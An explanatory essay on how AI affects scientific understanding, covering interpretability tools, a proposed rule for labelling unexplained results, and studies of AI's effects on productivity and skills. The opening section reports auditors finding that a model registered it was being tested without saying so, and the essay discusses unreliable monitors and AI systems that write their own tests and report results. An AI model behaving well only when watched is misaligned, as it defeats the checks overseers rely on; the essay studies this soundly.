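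A tool from May 2026 shows what researchers can do without a complete account of how a model works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the long list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one moment. One copy of the model turns the numbers into an English description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which pushes the first copy to put useful information into the text.

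Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this tool and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Such cases matter because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass all of them. The tool's training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a description could in principle help the second copy while misleading a person. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings by other methods.

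Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also reports that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people intend, often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team is therefore continuing some basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved in the same direction a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. The case for practical work is strong when laboratories replace their models every few months. If a complete account of a model took ten years, nobody would still be using that model, and the account would be useful only if its lessons carried over to later ones.

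Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about the old aim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, partly because of a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks they misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. Engineers had made those improvements to help networks learn, so in this case the changes that improved performance also made the network easier to understand. He calls the wider claim a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain why a model acted as it did. If he is right, the two teams may have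 turned away from a full account just as it was becoming easier.

The change of aim resembles the choice the basic–applied split recommends, since people who want a working monitor accept a less complete explanation. But the monitor is meant to supply understanding, in particular the ability to notice when a model fails, and it relies on neural networks that are themselves opaque. Someone who knows the mechanism behind a behaviour can check the monitor's reports, so applied work will probably keep needing results from basic work.

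### Whether "applied" is the right label

By the OECD's definitions, most of what AI laboratories do is applied research or experimental development. This classification groups together decisions that differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed. An engineer who adopts an unexplained trick for training a small network can remove it the next day, but a company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back.

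Faults can also accumulate when each system helps to build the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody notices and that all later generations inherit. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such fault is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If better understanding reduced the chance per generation to 1 per cent, the chance after ten generations would be just under 10 per cent. Doubling the speed of research would halve the time people had to find a fault.

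Real faults may not pass so reliably from one model to the next. A laboratory might remove one by accident when it changes its training data, or return to an earlier model once it knows that something is wrong. The inequality on harm and delay leaves out reversibility, which here depends partly on understanding. A company can reverse a bad decision only if it still has a model it can trust and knows which models those are.

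Calling AI research "applied" does not help decide how much of it people need to understand, because the label only describes the laboratory's aim. The case for caution depends on who could detect a failure and what they could still do about it. An engineer can check a trick that shortens training by an hour by repeating the measurement. But if a system will design its successor, write the tests and report the results, people need a way to check the system without relying on it.

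## Rules for using results before they are understood

Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use an unexplained drug as long as it is labeled as unexplained in the scientific record, and they would apply the same rule to every field. A mathematician could publish a proof that nobody can follow, and a chemist could use a catalyst that nobody can explain, if they disclosed this. Other researchers would then look for the explanations, starting with the results whose failure would do the most damage.

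This labelling rule is the main alternative to the basic–applied split. It works only if researchers eventually explain the results, which requires time, skill and the ability to recognise what they do not understand. Several recent studies suggest how AI affects their chances of doing so.

### More papers and less time

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. (*Nature* published the final version in 2026.) They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether it had used AI, and the model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 per cent. The most common AI methods in these papers were older ones, such as image-recognition networks. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received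 nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

This is only an association, because ambitious scientists may take up AI sooner and would have published more anyway. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they cannot fully establish the cause.

To measure the range of topics, the team used a program that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range than batches of other papers, probably because scientists use AI where data are plentiful. The study's title claims more than this result shows. If AI papers cluster together while other research continues as before, science as a whole still covers the same range of topics. That range narrows only if scientists abandon other topics for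 ones that suit AI, which this comparison cannot show.

Other studies also make the narrowing look less certain. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though novel papers can still be concentrated in the same few areas. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for shrinking topic diversity, among other changes, in about 2.5 million papers and reached the overall conclusion stated in its title.

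Two of Hao's less prominent findings may matter more for understanding. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so researchers may be using AI results without discussing them much. Teams that used AI also had fewer junior scientists (1.99 on average, compared with 2.89), who would normally be learning to explain and criticise results.

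Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of chatbot prose in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After an author's first abstract with these signs, their output rose by 36 to 60 per cent compared with similar authors, depending on the archive. This is again an association. The method uses a paper to date each author's first use of a chatbot, so the period after it always begins when the author is actively publishing.

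The team also found that, among papers written without a chatbot, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to be accepted later by a journal or conference. The opposite was true among papers written with one. Polished prose, never a reliable sign that an author had mastered a subject, is now even less reliable. But authors who used chatbots cited more books and more recent papers, and did not favour famous work, so the tools may have broadened their reading.

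The evidence on how much time AI saves scientists comes mostly from their own estimates. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, led the study with MIT researchers. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), scientists spend some of the saved time checking the AI's work. AI also helps less at the laboratory bench, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

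These findings suggest how researchers could come to neglect explanation without deciding to. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI increases the number of new ideas from ten a month to fifteen. After a year, sixty ideas are waiting to be tested, and the head of the laboratory has little reason to spend a month finding out why an earlier idea worked.

### An experiment on learning with AI

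Shen and Tamkin (2026) give much stronger evidence about cause in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, because they randomly assigned who could use AI. They recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

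On average, the group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks (the paper gives 17 per cent). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both exercises and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

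People used the assistant in very different ways:

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
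| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People chose these approaches, and the groups are tiny, so the table does not show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. Those who asked may simply have been more curious. But the table does suggest that people can learn while using AI if they make the effort.

The exercises lasted about half an hour and the assistant was a 2024 model, so this experiment cannot show whether scientists lose skills over a career. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across a population. Records of AI use show what people produce with it, but not what they could do alone.

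### Illusions of understanding

A researcher who wrongly believes that she understands a result will give it the wrong label. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that AI will make this mistake more common. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three illusions:

- *Explanatory depth*: scientists think they understand something better than they do. For example, they may take a model that predicts a disease with 97 per cent accuracy for an explanation of the disease.
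- *Exploratory breadth*: scientists think they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that AI can help them test.
- *Objectivity*: scientists think an AI tool has no point of view, or includes all points of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

Messeri and Crockett base the first illusion on experiments with the general public. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, although nobody had explained it to them. People who looked up explanations on the internet also overestimated what they knew. Messeri and Crockett predict that the other two illusions will arise when one way of doing research crowds out the rest. They fear a period in which "we produce more but understand less".

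Hao and colleagues' finding about data-rich topics fits the illusion of exploratory breadth, though they did not ask scientists what they believed they were exploring. Shen and Tamkin's experiment offers a little evidence against the illusion of depth. Participants who used AI rated their own learning lower than those who did not, so they seem to have noticed that they had learned less. Gaps in understanding may be harder to notice with a research result than with a programming exercise, especially when the AI supplies a fluent explanation.

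### Heidari and Mohseni's two-part test

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI will do the core tasks of science better than people, so that their argument does not depend on today's faults. They still think people should do science, because one of its essential aims is for people to understand the world and decide together what to do in it. From this they derive a test with two parts:

1. *Human understanding.* Researchers may hand a task to AI only if scientists as a group could still explain the results, defend them and argue against them without its help, and will keep the skills to do so.
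2. *Human direction.* Accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

They divide understanding into comprehension (people can explain a claim, its methods and its limits), critical assessment (people can challenge a claim and reject it if necessary) and capability retention (people can carry on without depending on one AI system). They think comprehension will often survive heavy use of AI, but the other two are more at risk. This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that their participants fell furthest behind at finding errors.

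The test applies to the community as a whole, not to each person, and its result depends on the research method. In a systematic review of published studies, most of the understanding comes from combining the findings, so AI can search for and screen the papers. An anthropologist living with the people she studies cannot hand over her conversations in the same way, because her relationship with them is how she studies them.

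The case for human direction applies even if AI makes good choices. Heidari and Mohseni compare it to an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting.

Nobody can see whether a scientist formed an opinion before consulting a chatbot, so Heidari and Mohseni mostly avoid rules about how people work. This is wise, because such rules are hard to enforce. In the first pilot study for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. Heidari and Mohseni would instead test whether people can answer for their work in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. For example, Heidari discloses that the AI model Claude suggested the wording of their two-part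 test, which the test allows if the two researchers can defend it.

### Labels, and what follows from them

Heidari and Mohseni separate *verified* findings from *understood* ones, which people can also explain. They propose four rules for the gap between the two:

- *Labelling.* When AI has found a result, the authors of the paper say whether anyone can explain it.
- *Dependence.* An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
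- *Building understanding.* Funders and universities treat explaining a verified finding as research in its own right, and pay for it and credit it accordingly.
- *Priority.* Researchers first explain findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect human choices about what to pursue.

The dependence rule matters because small doubts add up. If each unexplained finding has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, an argument that needs twenty of them has a 33 per cent chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰). Without labels, a reader would not know that the argument relied on unexplained findings.

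The rules are weaker for uses that nobody can undo. They give priority to explaining findings with such uses, but they do not delay the uses themselves. Once people have downloaded a powerful AI model, an accurate label cannot undo its release. These cases also need a rule about when to wait.

A yes-or-no label can also mislead. Terfenadine would have counted as understood because doctors knew how it relieved hay fever, though they didn't know how it could harm the heart. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have counted as not understood in late November, though mathematicians could by then explain its last two stages but not the long first stage. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, so a label would be better if it stated which part of a result people can explain. Someone would also have to update it, since it may be wrong within a week of the paper's publication.

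### When lives depend on speed

The obvious objection is that explanation takes time and money that could have saved lives. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules govern what scientists record as understood, and do not forbid anyone to use a treatment that works. They add that people are less able to foresee and correct the effects of something nobody understands. In the extreme, they write, humanity's survival depends on people being able to repair or replace the systems they rely on. They concede that the objection still has some force, because researchers explaining a working drug are not looking for the next one.

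The first reply is the strongest. In the earlier calculation, waiting for an explanation led to 5,000 deaths because the treatment went unused for five years. Under the labelling rule, it would start saving lives at once while researchers studied it. Patients would still face the higher risk of failure until researchers found the explanation, but doctors who saw the label might at least watch for trouble.

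Sometimes speed matters so much that researchers may want to skip understanding during the research, for example by letting AI run and interpret an entire search for a vaccine. Heidari and Mohseni propose an *urgent-need track* for such cases, with four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional. The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, must agree through a democratic process. Researchers must disclose what they did, and the results must get priority for later explanation. People would still decide what to look for and what the findings mean.

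The democratic condition is the hardest to meet because the cases that need the track leave the least time for debate. A parliament could decide in advance who may invoke the track and for how long, as many already do for other emergencies.

### Whether relying on AI is any different from relying on experts

Scientists have always used results they could not check themselves, as when a biologist trusts the physicist who designed her microscope. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Inkeri Koskinen (2023) argues that AI disturbs this arrangement. On the usual view, scientists can depend on work they do not understand because they trust the colleagues who did it, and they can trust only people who can answer for their actions. But when a network is opaque to everyone, no colleague understands all that it has learned.

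Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that AI poses no new problem of this kind, and uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Biologists need good evidence that the network is reliable for a given purpose, and they need to trust the people who gathered that evidence, not the network itself. CASP, the structure-prediction contest, provided both.

Heidari and Mohseni grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they object that understanding is a separate aim. When a biologist depends on a physicist, the physicist understands the result and can answer questions about it and defend it, whereas nobody may understand a result when everyone depends on an AI system. They make the same reply to people who point out that science is always losing skills, such as doing statistics by hand. In the past, those skills usually passed to specialists or toolmakers, so someone still had them.

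Ortmann seems right about whether biologists may use AlphaFold's structures, and Heidari and Mohseni seem right about what biologists lack if they only use them. But Ortmann's argument depends heavily on the words "for a given purpose". AlphaFold 3 did very well on standard tests of where drugs bind, but it still placed molecules in pockets that researchers had altered so that the molecules no longer fitted. Someone has to work out where the evidence of reliability stops applying, and the researchers who did so here relied on some knowledge of chemistry. Reliability can therefore replace understanding of the network more easily than understanding of the subject.

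### Mathematicians' guidelines and the industrial comparison

In June 2026 sixteen researchers from fifteen universities issued the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to Heidari and Mohseni, it bases its norms for AI on the value of understanding, as their framework does. But it covers only mathematics, where researchers can usually wait for an explanation. Heidari and Mohseni needed a rule that would also work in a hospital, which is presumably why they separate using a result from understanding it.

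Jeannot, who wrote his essay in the spirit of the declaration, is more worried about institutions than about single results. He compares AI-driven research to the industrial revolution. Machine operators replaced craftsmen who knew a whole trade, and supervisors of AI agents may likewise replace scientists who carry a question from start to finish. Output rises, but the old skills can disappear within a generation.

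Jeannot thinks money will push institutions in this direction. Computers become obsolete in three to five years, so buyers have to use them heavily from the start. A doctoral student takes years to train but may then do research and teach others for three decades. If AI can do in hours what a student does in three years, an institution that needs results soon will buy more computing and train fewer students. Eventually too few people will know enough to correct the AI's mistakes. Hao's figures on junior scientists are consistent with this, although small teams may use AI because they are already short of juniors.

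He also fears that errors will accumulate. Different people producing and checking a result tend to make different mistakes, but AI systems built on the same model share blind spots, as the A-Lab's prediction and analysis did. Later models may then learn from the flawed result. Labels would help researchers trace such an error only after someone outside this process had found it.

Jeannot's other concern is who chooses the research questions, which Heidari and Mohseni treat under human direction. His example is the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that aims to double scientific productivity in ten years by using AI agents throughout the research process. Its priorities include energy, materials and biotechnology but, he writes, not climate science. People chose those priorities, so human direction alone does not guarantee that the people affected have a say. Heidari and Mohseni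 would require that they have one, but Jeannot offers no comparable test. His essay is more useful as a list of what could go wrong even if every paper were labelled honestly.

### One drug and one theorem

Suppose halicin, the antibiotic found by a neural network, had passed large human trials before anyone studied how it kills bacteria. The table compares how the two rules would treat this imaginary halicin and the real proof of the Riemann hypothesis as it stood the day after its release.

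| | Basic–applied split | Labelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Halicin: may people use it? | Yes | Yes, with a label |
| Halicin: must anyone explain it? | No | Yes, and soon, because a failure could kill patients |
| Riemann proof: may people use it? | A programmer may, but mathematicians should not treat it as finished research | Yes, with a label |
| Riemann proof: must anyone explain it? | Yes, because explanation is the aim of the field | Yes, and soon, because hundreds of results depend on it |

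The split and the labelling rule both allow doctors to prescribe the drug, but the split requires nothing more of applied researchers once a drug works. The labelling rule is clearly better on this point. If nobody had studied terfenadine's side effect, drug companies would not know to test new molecules for it.

The labelling rule and the split differ on whether mathematicians may use the theorem now. Gary Miller's test for prime numbers depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Under the labelling rule, a number theorist can rely on the test in her own research if she mentions that nobody yet understands the proof behind it. A strict defender of the split would want her to wait for an explanation, though it is hard to see what she would gain, since computers have checked the proof so thoroughly. A milder defender would let her go ahead as long as mathematicians keep trying to understand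 the proof, which is nearly the same as the labelling rule.

The labelling rule also lets a funder with limited money compare an unexplained drug with an unexplained theorem and decide which to explain first. The drug would usually come first, because a fault in it could kill people, while a fault in a thoroughly checked proof is very unlikely. The split between applied and basic science gives the opposite order, because it requires an explanation only for the theorem.

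### Who would pay, and whether companies would comply

Scientists currently have little reason to explain other people's results. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes incentives that reward speed and volume regardless of how AI affects rigour or understanding. It cites a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Only 22 per cent of the American respondents expected the tools to improve the quality of their work.

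Heidari and Mohseni want universities to judge researchers on a few chosen works and to give more credit for teaching, review articles and training students. They want journals to limit how many papers each author can submit. They also want funders to ask applicants how they plan to use AI and still understand their results, and to pay for work that explains results AI has found. Tao similarly wants to reward digestion in mathematics.

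Public money seems the natural way to fund studies of how drugs work, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the discoverer. The company that made terfenadine could not charge its rivals for what they learned from the drug. But these studies could be expensive. Jonathan Stokes, the antibiotics researcher, estimates that a thorough study of one drug's mechanism costs about $2 million, so $100 million would pay for fifty. His laboratory spent roughly US$43,000 studying enterololin with AI's help. At that price, the same sum would pay for more than two thousand studies, though few drugs would be so easy. AI may therefore make the labelling rule affordable, provided that people test its explanations as carefully as his laboratory did.

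Companies are a harder problem because they produce many of the results that need labels but, as Heidari and Mohseni concede, are not bound by the scientific community's norms. Heidari and Mohseni would judge a company by whether it releases results openly, with proofs that a computer can check, and helps pay for the work of understanding them. By that standard the record is mixed. OpenAI released its 722 mathematics manuscripts openly, but more than half came without proofs a computer could check, and there were far too many for mathematicians to examine quickly. Anthropic's staff wrote a shorter version of the Riemann proof and added a guide for readers, but that proof had brought the company a great deal of attention, and few companies will do as much for a minor lemma.

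Outside pressure can work. *Scientific slop* reports that Google DeepMind at first restricted access to AlphaFold 3 and released the code only after scientists complained. But the scientists were objecting to results they could not reproduce, not to a lack of explanation. Companies may also pay more attention to checking results than to explaining them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the biggest question for policymakers and funders "how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas". Solving only that problem would make the number of verified results that nobody understands grow even faster.

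Companies are most likely to comply when they need something from whoever sets the rule. A journal can refuse an unlabeled paper, and a drug regulator could approve an unexplained drug on condition that its maker funds a study of the mechanism. Zittrain's proposal that companies deposit their data and algorithms for academics to study would go further but would need a law. A company that keeps a new industrial catalyst secret needs nothing from a journal, and outsiders may never learn that it is using something unexplained.
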